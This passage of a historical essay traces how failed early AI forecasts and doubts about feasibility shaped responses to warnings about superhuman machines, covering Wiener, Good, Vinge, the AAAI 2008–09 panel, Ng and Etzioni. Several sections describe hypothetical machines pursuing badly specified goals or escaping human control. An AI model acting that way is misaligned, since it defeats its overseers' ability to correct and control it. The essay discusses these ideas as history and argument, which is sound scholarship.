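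### Shame, money or honest doubt

The best-supported explanation is that researchers sincerely doubted human-level machines were near. In Michie's survey, many already thought such machines were more than 50 years away, before Winston and Rich wrote their definitions. People with that view had no reason to discuss them as a practical matter. Brooks, Hayes and Ford all published reasons for working on something else, and Nilsson himself named the difficulty of building general systems as one cause of the change.

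Doubt and failed forecasts partly overlap as causes, because people who spend ten years on a problem and get nowhere learn that it is hard and reasonably expect less afterwards. Stigma is a further explanation only if some researchers thought human-level machines were fairly near, or worth working toward, and kept quiet about it.

The need for funding pushed researchers in the same direction. In a report to ARPA, the AAAI presented AI as a source of systems that would meet national needs. It expected useful but limited versions within five years and full versions in one or two decades at the earliest. Researchers were still making forecasts for sponsors, but now they forecast products. They were also under pressure to show steady progress. Hayes-Roth (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a field ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress and suggests that most researchers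 and sponsors would agree. This was easier for someone improving a speech recognizer, who could report a lower error rate each year, than for someone working on general intelligence, who had no comparable number to report.

Specialized methods were also working. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could take usable dictation, and from 1996 commercial machines used a neural network from Bell Labs to read the digits on checks. A graduate student could have chosen to work on such methods because of these results, without being embarrassed by Herbert Simon's failed forecasts.

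The embarrassment that does appear is sometimes about later failures rather than the founders. In *21st-Century AI*, an introduction to a journal issue, Menzies (2003) says that AI had many reasons to be proud but that "it wasn't always this way." He then describes the collapse of the expert systems boom, during which hardly anyone had promised human-level machines.

Better evidence could distinguish stigma from disagreement. If researchers were hiding their views, their anonymous survey answers and private letters should give earlier dates than their signed articles. They should also have spoken more freely after getting tenure or making a fortune. There should be written objections from referees and hiring committees to the topic itself, not only to weak work on it. Muehlhauser suggests collecting every edition of the major textbooks, which could show whether the definitions changed after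 a public embarrassment or after a technical disappointment.

The existing evidence fits both explanations, so it does little to decide between them. If stigma kept researchers quiet, we would expect famous older men such as McCarthy and Nilsson to speak up, because they had little to lose, and they did. But they had also formed their hopes in the optimistic years, so they would probably have spoken up even without a stigma. The best sign of concealment is McDermott's account of researchers who were dignified in public and weird in private, but it concerns unusual ideas in general. Doubt and the success of narrower work probably explain most of the silence. Shame may have had more effect on how researchers talked about the subject, including their readiness to call people dreamers.

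### How the subject became respectable again

In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. A Stanford team's modified Volkswagen won in six hours and 53 minutes. According to a summary of the New York Times report *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (Markoff, 2005), it was a major victory for a field "long beset by disappointment." In an extract posted as *Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Moravec says that decades of disappointing experiments had convinced many informed observers that the problems would remain unsolved for many decades more. "But now everyone knows differently," he said. He was exaggerating, but the people he described had changed their minds because of a result.

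*The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, published in American Scientist in 2012, still treated it as an open question whether AI would create humanlike machines or only "show how much a mindless machine can do." Neural networks then exceeded expectations in one application after another. After so many years of disappointment with AI, Haigh writes, the surprises were "coming on the upside." DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari video games, beat the best human players of Go, and predicted the shapes of proteins.

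Arguments about superhuman machines had been available throughout. Good published the case for an intelligence explosion in 1965, Schwartz restated much of it in 1987, and it is central to Bostrom's 2014 book. The core of the argument hardly changed in that half century, so results in AI probably explain most of the change in its reception. They don't explain all of it, because winning at Go doesn't make a program obviously frightening. Bostrom and others gave people a reason to fear superhuman machines at a time when more of them were prepared to believe that such machines might exist.

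AI researchers were slow to accept the subject. When Bostrom spoke at the AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix, he was more controversial than any other speaker in recent memory, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence where's the philosophical scrutiny*. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wondered why his colleagues did not ask how to make sure that more capable AI would be beneficial. He considered inertia, a habit of pushing technology forward without looking where it was going, and the possibility that he was wrong about the danger. He did not suggest embarrassment over old forecasts as an explanation there. By 2023 hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

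The name "artificial intelligence" also came back. Haigh says that by the time Wooldridge's book appeared in 2021, neural network researchers had started using the name for their own work, so Wooldridge's remark about irritated machine learning experts was already out of date. Haigh thinks the researchers chose it because films and novels had made it familiar to everyone, while "machine learning" sounded technical.

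## Were early warnings dismissed because forecasts had failed?

If missed forecasts made people dismiss warnings about machines, then warnings from before November 1967, when Simon's ten years ran out, should have had a better reception than later ones. Five well-known warnings fall on either side of that date:

- 1951: Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.
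- 1960: Wiener warned that a fast learning machine could carry out a badly stated goal before anyone managed to stop it.
- 1965: I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.
- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should never hand some decisions, such as a judge's, to computers, however capable the computers became.
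- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, told a NASA audience that superhuman machines would probably be possible within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

These are only the best-known examples. Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993 and found that they developed gradually as they passed from one person to another.

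The two most eminent people to warn about superhuman machines died before the forecasts came due, Turing in 1954 and Wiener in 1964. Attention to such warnings might therefore have fallen around 1967 even if every forecast had come true.

### Replies before the deadline

Turing expected that building such machines would meet "great opposition" unless religious toleration had advanced greatly since Galileo's day, and that intellectuals would fear for their jobs. He thought this fear would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. His talk was also hard to find in print. A philosophy journal published it in 1996 in a series for documents that were not readily available.

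Wiener's article reached far more people because it appeared in *Science*. His main example was IBM's checkers program, which studied past games and adjusted its own strategy. After 10 to 20 hours of training it could beat its programmer, so Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had complete control of it. He then imagined a learning machine deciding when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw," a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

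Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will." He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel also wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, a claim Wiener had rejected at the start of his article.

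Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument did not require one. The machine in the war example follows its rules perfectly, and the danger comes from rules that describe the goal badly. One of Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions could be disastrous in the same way. Samuel also had little reason to be disappointed with AI, since his own program was one of its clearest successes.

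Paul Armer of RAND surveyed the wider dispute in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, an essay that appeared in the 1963 anthology of AI papers. The dispute was mostly about whether machines could be intelligent at all, and people had taken sides years before Simon's deadline, as Richard Bellman did in his 1958 letter.

Wiener's warning still attracted public attention. In "Machines Smarter Than Men?", a 1964 *U.S. News & World Report* interview, he said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. He said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness."

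That October, *Fortune* ran *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article on whether people should worry. It described three fears. The first was mass unemployment, which occupied columnists. The second was that computers would become so intelligent that they would leave most people in a humiliatingly inferior role, and the third was that people would let computers make moral and social decisions for them. Burck listed Simon's four predictions and reported that Simon still stood by them with three years to go, so readers of a major business magazine heard about the forecasts before they failed.

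Burck relied heavily on Samuel in discussing superior machines. Samuel thought people would remain dominant because they would have to understand intelligence before they could program it. He admitted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

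Burck also estimated that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures give far less. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of his estimate.

Burck also discussed a recent article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make the decisions. He found their case one-sided and said it came from "supposition and extrapolation" instead of experience, although he thought only fools would ignore it. The same objection applies to any warning about a machine that does not exist yet, whether or not earlier forecasts have failed.

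### Replies after the deadline

The clearest case of someone dismissing a warning because forecasts had failed is from 1972, when Hubert Dreyfus answered Minsky's worry about controlling self-improving machines by pointing to Simon's predictions. James Lighthill applied similar reasoning to new forecasts rather than to warnings.

Samuel returned to Wiener's warning long after the deadline, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He considered these fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed so much to human progress. He did not mention Simon's predictions or any other missed deadline, and he said that computers had developed in startling ways that Wiener could not have foreseen in 1952, so he does not seem to have been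 disappointed by slow progress. Samuel treated the warning itself as a failed forecast, which was hasty because Wiener had not said when the harm would come.

Weizenbaum's book drew hostile replies, but the dispute was largely about ethics. In his review, John McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. Critics could not have rebutted Weizenbaum's main objection by pointing to missed forecasts, because it applied even to computers that did the job well.

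Good's warning drew little response. In 1970 he proposed an association to discuss the consequences of ultraintelligent machines, but for about forty years hardly anyone seems to have cited the paper for that discussion. This is consistent with readers discounting the warning because earlier forecasts had failed, but it doesn't show why they ignored it. Good had also published his own predicted dates, so a reader in the 2000s who distrusted him may have been thinking of those rather than Simon's.

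Vinge's 1993 text mentions that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge responded by being more specific, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Platt was evidently using the field's record against such claims, but his objection was about timing and doesn't show that he thought such machines would be safe. Vinge's text is also hard to classify because it was both a forecast and a warning. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes his attitude to the transition as "deep deterministic pessimism."

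### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The most authoritative response came from the AI researchers' association, AAAI. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI said the panel would respond to concerns about losing control of machines, including the ideas of Good and Vinge.

The 25 members were leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng; Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles; and David Waltz, one of the few people to have published a forecast of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Neither Vinge nor the surviving founders McCarthy and Minsky took part. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. Horvitz,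 Selman and six other members were due to present highlights at an international AI conference that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the panelists also agreed that research into verifying how complex systems behave was valuable. Some wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better, which suggests they didn't think the idea was absurd.

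The interim report gives few reasons for the skepticism. It associates the fears with lay people, futurists, novels and films, but that doesn't show whether the fears are justified. It comes closest to giving a reason when it compares AI researchers with the biologists of 1975, who had to deal urgently with rapid developments. But AI had made steady progress, and its researchers openly called the pace "somewhat disappointing," given the hopes of earlier years.

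This partly fits the credibility hypothesis, because Horvitz and Selman referred to disappointed hopes when explaining why AI was less urgent. But slow progress is itself a reason to expect any danger to come later, even for someone who has never heard of the old forecasts.

Selman described the mood more bluntly about five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that people had felt they were "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped." This is good evidence that experts heard warnings as hype, but it doesn't show whose hype they had in mind. The 2009 report mentions Ray Kurzweil and a forthcoming film with the title of his book, *The Singularity Is Near*, but none of the founders' forecasts. Kurzweil predicted runaway machine improvement in 2045, so his forecast could not yet have failed, though panelists may have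 found it extravagant.

According to Selman, many researchers changed their minds in the next five years, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear.

### Explanations offered later

Several people have since linked the dismissal of warnings to disappointed hopes. A 2012 book reprinted the interim report with comments, in a chapter called *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). One commentator, Itamar Arel, thought the report reflected "disappointment and frustration" that a long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He warned that dismissing the possibility of human-level machines might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions." Arel was not on the panel and was inferring its members' motives from what they had written. Vinge, whose comment was much more relaxed, agreed with several of the panel's points and said nobody needed to "cry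 in the wilderness" for help.

The AI researcher David Krueger has come closest to stating the whole hypothesis. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), he wrote that by 2012, after several failed cycles of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When people outside the field raised the danger again, he wrote, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. Krueger had spent ten years in the field by 2023, so he could describe its attitudes in the 2010s from experience, but he was inferring how those attitudes had arisen before he joined.

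Muehlhauser began his 2016 study partly because he and his colleagues had encountered the view that past hype should make people expect current projections to be too optimistic. They were investigating the risks of advanced AI for a charitable funder, so the old forecasts were still affecting discussions of risk almost fifty years after Simon's deadline. But they chose to examine this view and did not give it as a reason for ignoring the risks.

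*Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) argues against Good that sixty years have passed without the intelligence explosion he described. This treats a conditional argument as a failed forecast. Good described what would follow once a machine could design better machines than people can, and for most of those sixty years nobody had anything close to such a machine. The paper also says that experiments in self-improvement produce modest gains and then level off, but AI systems now help develop new ones.

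### Fear of losing control in the press

Newspaper coverage gives some idea of how the fear spread beyond experts. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) took over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots from more than 3 million New York Times articles spanning 30 years. Three paid workers labeled each paragraph for particular hopes and fears, and a hope or fear counted if even one worker marked it. When the researchers checked the paragraphs marked for concern about military uses of AI, about 80 percent expressed that concern. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the mislabeled paragraphs but missed 41 percent of those that did express the concern.

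The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled from the late 1980s to the 2010s, but such fears were still rare, with 231 mentions in 30 years. Complaints about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988. AI coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009.

The fear of losing control of AI was less common when disappointment was greatest, but this may not show that failed forecasts led people to discount warnings. The fear grew as neural networks improved, and better machines would have worried people whatever they thought of the old forecasts. Complaints about lack of progress also increased again in the last years of the study, and many of those articles recalled earlier disappointments. So the fear could spread even while journalists were reminding readers of AI's failures.

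This study can't be used to compare coverage before and after 1967, because its full articles begin in 1986. Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries for 1956 to 1986. Of these, 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. Their search would have missed stories about "electronic brains." Still, readers of the Times probably saw few forecasts or warnings under the name of artificial intelligence during the ten years covered by Simon's forecast.

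### Optimists who were not alarmed

The credibility hypothesis assumes that people who expected superhuman machines would have worried about them. The founders of AI are a good test of this because they believed their own forecasts. Most of them seldom expressed alarm. Burck wrote that in 1964 Simon and Newell expected a program would one day let a machine do practically everything a brain can do, but he reported no worry from either of them. Minsky thought the world was on the threshold of an era that might be "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines." In a 1961 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Minsky was "very optimistic" about where the work would lead.

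Good and Minsky were exceptions. Good gave early dates and also worried about control. Minsky wrote the editorial that Dreyfus answered in 1972, and according to Longterm Wiki, he also made statements about the risks of AI in the 1980s and 1990s. By then the field's most famous forecasts had failed, so the failures evidently didn't stop him from taking the danger seriously.

The founders' example suggests that believing the forecasts was not enough to make someone worry. Simon thought very capable machines were likely, but he seems to have thought harm from them unlikely, or not to have considered it much. Even if the public had trusted his forecasts completely, it might have shared his optimism. People also needed a reason to think such machines would be hard to control. Wiener and Good had offered reasons, but few of the founders pursued them.

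### The result of the timing test

The timing counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, that warnings were neglected mainly because earlier forecasts had failed. Samuel and Burck made their objections before the forecasts' deadline, and the surviving evidence shows no clear fall in concern after it. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, about half of the experts who answered still rated the risk of a machine takeover as more than negligible. The weak version remains plausible, because Dreyfus used the missed forecasts against a warning and the AAAI panel's chairs mentioned disappointed hopes. But these are only two documented cases in more than forty years, and the second is ambiguous.

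Two other explanations fit the years before 1967 better. One is that the warnings gave researchers no problem to work on. Burden et al. (2023) describe most thought before 2000 about human-level AI and aligning machines with human goals as "extremely speculative," and nobody in 1960 could run an experiment on a machine smarter than its makers. But researchers could have studied Wiener's problem of badly stated goals in small programs, so this explanation has limits. The other is that the public worried mainly about jobs. Turing foresaw that fear in 1951, and Burck found that it dominated the commentary in 1964, when unemployment was a familiar problem, unlike a machine takeover. Failed forecasts better explain why some experts called later warnings hype instead of merely ignoring them, but they can't explain why Samuel rejected Wiener's warning in 1960.

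## How does doubt about feasibility dismiss both promises and warnings?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought warnings about superhuman machines to a wide audience in 2014. Many critics replied that nobody could build such a machine, or at least not for a very long time, and did not discuss whether it would be dangerous. This argument, called feasibility skepticism, works against optimists and pessimists alike, because the promise that AI will transform the world and the warning that it may destroy us both assume that somebody can build the machine.

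Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that whether human-level AI will transform society is "analytically prior" to whether it will help or harm, and they think people tend to skip the first question. Less than two weeks after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited it as the judgment of the scientists who had developed the technology. He didn't mention that other experts doubted human-level AI was coming at all.

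Skeptics can reasonably ignore how dangerous a superhuman machine would be only if they put the chance of building it at zero, because even a small chance of a very large loss can be worth preventing.

### Impossible, impossible for now, or too far away

Some skeptics say that no machine could ever be intelligent. In the 1980s the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn developed arguments of this kind, which Fisher and Severini summarize as the view that intelligence may depend on features of biology that no computer shares. Even if that is right, it is a weak answer to Norbert Wiener's warning. In his bottle factory example, a machine ruins its owner by following a badly chosen instruction, which it can do without understanding anything.

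A 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible." Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), objects that the report gave no evidence for this claim. He asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

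Other skeptics say only that present methods will not work. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms." A better method would remove this kind of doubt. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that he and his colleagues all hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one."

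The mildest doubt is that the machine is possible but too far off to matter. This is a good reason for an investor not to fund it, since few people will wait a century for a return. It is a weaker reason to ignore a warning, because preparation can also take a long time.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng gave the best-known version of the argument from remoteness in the 2015 interview. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively yet, and evil AI might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 and, according to Fortune (2016), added that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject but didn't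 want to be on one.

Ng's doubt applied only to superhuman machines. He was "wildly optimistic" about AI's benefits and worried that it would put people out of work.

Russell replies that when to start depends on both how long the solution will take and when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Similarly, if safe methods take 30 years to develop and a superhuman machine is 40 years away, work has to begin within ten years. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

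This reply is convincing if there is useful work to do now, which Ng denied. But his confidence about the date is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody could predict the breakthrough. If it could come at any time, it could come much sooner than in hundreds of years.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to support the argument from remoteness with data. In March 2016 the AI researchers' association AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers it has honored for sustained contributions. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied:

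| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon." He added the answers of more than 25 years to the "never" answers and reported that about 92 percent of the Fellows put superintelligence beyond that horizon. His article appeared under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

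In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, point out that the survey had not asked about a threat. They say that Russell had answered "more than 25 years," although he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. They add that the headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. By Etzioni's reasoning, they argue, people should also ignore any effects of climate change that are more than 25 years away.

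They are right about the survey. The 25-year cutoff concealed a lot, as one respondent's comment, quoted by BioEdge, shows: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Etzioni's view was also milder than the headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent.

But Dafoe and Russell make a historical mistake. They say that Turing, Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all warned of the risks, and that to their knowledge none of them ever claimed superintelligent AI was imminent. Good had once guessed it would arrive in 1978, and Minsky had predicted it within a generation. A critic can fairly hold those predictions against them, but Good's argument about control doesn't depend on the dates.

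Ng based his doubt on the software he was building, and Etzioni based his on the opinions of colleagues, so neither argument depends on early forecasts having failed. Critics who describe warnings as a form of advertising give the old forecasts more prominence.

### Warnings as hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so helps to spread them. Vice later applied the essay to talk of AI doom. The AI researcher Yann LeCun praised Vinsel's essay and, in a post, described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on hype from the technology's advocates (LeCun, 2023).

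The idea of criti-hype explains how a frightening article can help a company sell its product. A reader who is told that a program is clever enough to end civilization may conclude that it can also run a call center. But calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is false, because the term applies only if the claim the warning repeats is inflated, and somebody has to establish that separately. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related point in testimony to Canadian legislators, recorded by openparliament.ca. He agreed that many people who had warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that nuclear weapons turned out to be real.

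The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the claim underlying both the promises and the warnings is false. The publisher's description of their book *The AI Con* (2025) says that computers are "definitely not" about to become better than people at everything, and calls fears that they are "symptoms of the hype." In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its doomers as two sides of the same coin. They also use the field's history. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract on their theme in Literary Hub, says that AI's founders won Cold War funding with "huge claims with little to no empirical support" and that today's boosters do the same.

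### Simon beside Altman and Musk

In a February 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh wrote that in 1960 Simon had predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence "within a decade", and that today's technology leaders were even more confident. As of 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it within four or five years and Elon Musk within one or two.

Haigh makes Simon sound bolder than he was. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and his ten-year forecast was that they would match, not surpass, some of the brain's abilities. But Haigh's suspicion of short deadlines was reasonable, and Musk's deadline has already moved. In a recording that Justin Hendrix played on a March 2026 podcast, *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype*, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and by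 the end of the next year at the latest.

Haigh then extends his criticism from forecasts to warnings. He calls the 2023 extinction statement an example of criti-hype. He writes that an industry telling the public its products are enormously dangerous, odd as that may seem, reinforces the idea that AI matters more than anything else. He also finds it suspicious that the founders of leading AI companies say their research could well end humanity but is still worth continuing.

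His most original argument is about the name "artificial intelligence." He asks readers to imagine that researchers had never gone back to using it. A warning that "large language models will kill us all" would have prompted the question "how, exactly?" But everyone has seen a Terminator film, so a warning about artificial intelligence seems to need no explanation. Bender makes a similar argument in her 2026 encyclopedia article. She traces the public's picture of thinking machines to works like Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot," and says that scientists who talk about AI take advantage of that picture.

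Haigh's question is a good test for any warning, and some warnings pass it. Dafoe and Russell say the risk comes from using "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives," and doesn't require a malevolent or conscious machine. Their argument at least outlines how harm could happen, and it doesn't rely on the AI label or on a film. Fiction can also make a warning less believable, as it seems to have done for the skeptical AAAI panel of 2008–09.

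### Hinton and the radiologists

The clearest recent example of someone using a missed forecast against a warning involves Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

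That did not happen. According to Fortune, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over ten years, and there is still a shortage. Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

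Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn that AI could threaten humanity. In October 2024, just after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, a radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic that it was "telling" that Hinton had moved on from radiologists to existential risk. The writer complained that people can always update failed predictions of doom, and noted that Hinton had recently given himself another 10 or 15 years. This is the kind of evidence that would support the credibility hypothesis, because the writer treats a missed forecast about jobs as a reason to distrust a warning about superhuman machines. But the writer also admitted that they couldn't disprove the warning.

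The missed forecast counts against Hinton's sense of timing and his use of words like "obvious," but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the original remark, found Hinton's prediction about images compelling but separates it from the advice to stop training radiologists, which did not follow from it. A radiologist does more than read scans, so a program could read them very well without replacing anyone. Fortune (2026) draws a suitably narrow conclusion, that warnings about AI taking jobs may be oversold.

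### Who gains from a warning

Companies can profit from warnings about their own products. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, says some of the people warning about AI are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. *Humanity in the Age of AI* makes the same complaint from the political left, arguing that dominant firms escape antitrust and privacy rules by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, while talk of extinction distracts the public from their power. Bender and Hanna accept that some people who signed public statements about AI risk were sincere, but say that for others signing was "a running of the con," in a passage quoted by Religion News Service.

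This is the skeptics' best argument for caution, because outsiders can't easily check what a company says its products will be able to do. But it applies poorly to many of the people who have given warnings. Turing and Wiener had no AI company, and Hinton gave up a job at one. Andreessen also has a financial motive, since he invests in AI and regulation could cost him money. Such a motive is a good reason to demand evidence from the person who has it, but it doesn't show whether a machine would be controllable.

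### Why a promise can fail while a warning stands

A simple model shows how much doubt is needed to dismiss each kind of claim. Let p be the chance that someone builds a superhuman machine within twenty years. A promise deserves money if

p × benefit > cost of the project

and a warning deserves precautions if

p × loss prevented > cost of the precautions

Suppose a project costs $100 billion and will return $1 trillion if the machine arrives. Suppose also that the machine, once built, has a 20 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's output of the world economy. Safety research costing $10 billion would reduce that chance to 18 percent. If someone builds the machine, the research prevents an expected loss of 2 percent of $100 trillion, or $2 trillion.

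| Chance of the machine (p) | Expected return on the $100 billion project | Expected loss prevented by the $10 billion of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion: worth funding | $1 trillion: worth funding |
| 5% | $50 billion: not worth funding | $100 billion: worth funding |
| 0.1% | $1 billion: not worth funding | $2 billion: not worth funding |

The project is worth funding only if p is above 10 percent, while the safety research is worth funding if p is above 0.5 percent. When p falls from 50 percent to 5, the investor should not fund the project, but the research is still worth ten times what it costs. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the warning because the promise has become a bad investment.

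The numbers are invented, and other numbers could reverse the result. A precaution that cost $200 billion would be worthwhile at 50 percent and wasteful at 5. A project that cost only $10 billion would be a good investment at 5 percent. So doubt weakens warnings less than promises only when the precautions are cheap compared with the loss. Ng also thought fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom," which would mean the precautions were not as cheap as they looked. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued similarly that talk of a future AI doomsday was crowding out present risks. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) responds to that editorial.

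A ban on building superhuman machines is unusual because its main drawback could be the loss of whatever good they would have done, and nobody loses that if they are impossible. The ban's expected benefit and expected harm therefore both shrink as the probability that such machines are possible falls, so doubt about feasibility does little to settle whether the ban is a good idea. That doubt matters more if the ban would also stop useful, ordinary AI.

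Skeptics can reply, with good reason, that if the possible loss is unlimited, the model justifies any precaution whenever p is above zero. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), a post on a security company's blog, comes close to this reasoning when it appeals to a "limitless downside" and says that improbable is not impossible. The same reasoning would justify spending everything to prevent any imaginable catastrophe. It could even justify opposite policies, since a superhuman machine might also save humanity from a plague or an asteroid. Blaise Pascal's wager, that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence because the reward is infinite, has the same problem.

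This reply works against a warning that relies only on the size of the loss, but not against one supported by a substantial probability and some reason to believe it. The estimates in two surveys of researchers may be wrong, but they are not tiny. Three-quarters of the Fellows who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence eventually. In a survey that Bostrom cited, more than half of the leading researchers who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

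### What is left of the doubt in late 2026

Claims about what present methods cannot do have fared worst. In his 2025 column, Haigh argued that language models build sentences one word at a time from patterns in existing text, which hinders them from producing new ideas. He also tested ChatGPT on six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant should switch doors after the host reveals a goat. Haigh changed a word or two in each version so that switching would not help. In one, the host opened a door to reveal the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, and Haigh concluded that it was "just faking it."

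Haigh's test exposed a real weakness in the program he used. But the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture and the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, both from 2026, can't have been copied from earlier text. Haigh allowed that chatbots would be combined with other methods, so he could reply that the newer systems are different. That reply would only show how quickly doubts about current methods can become outdated.

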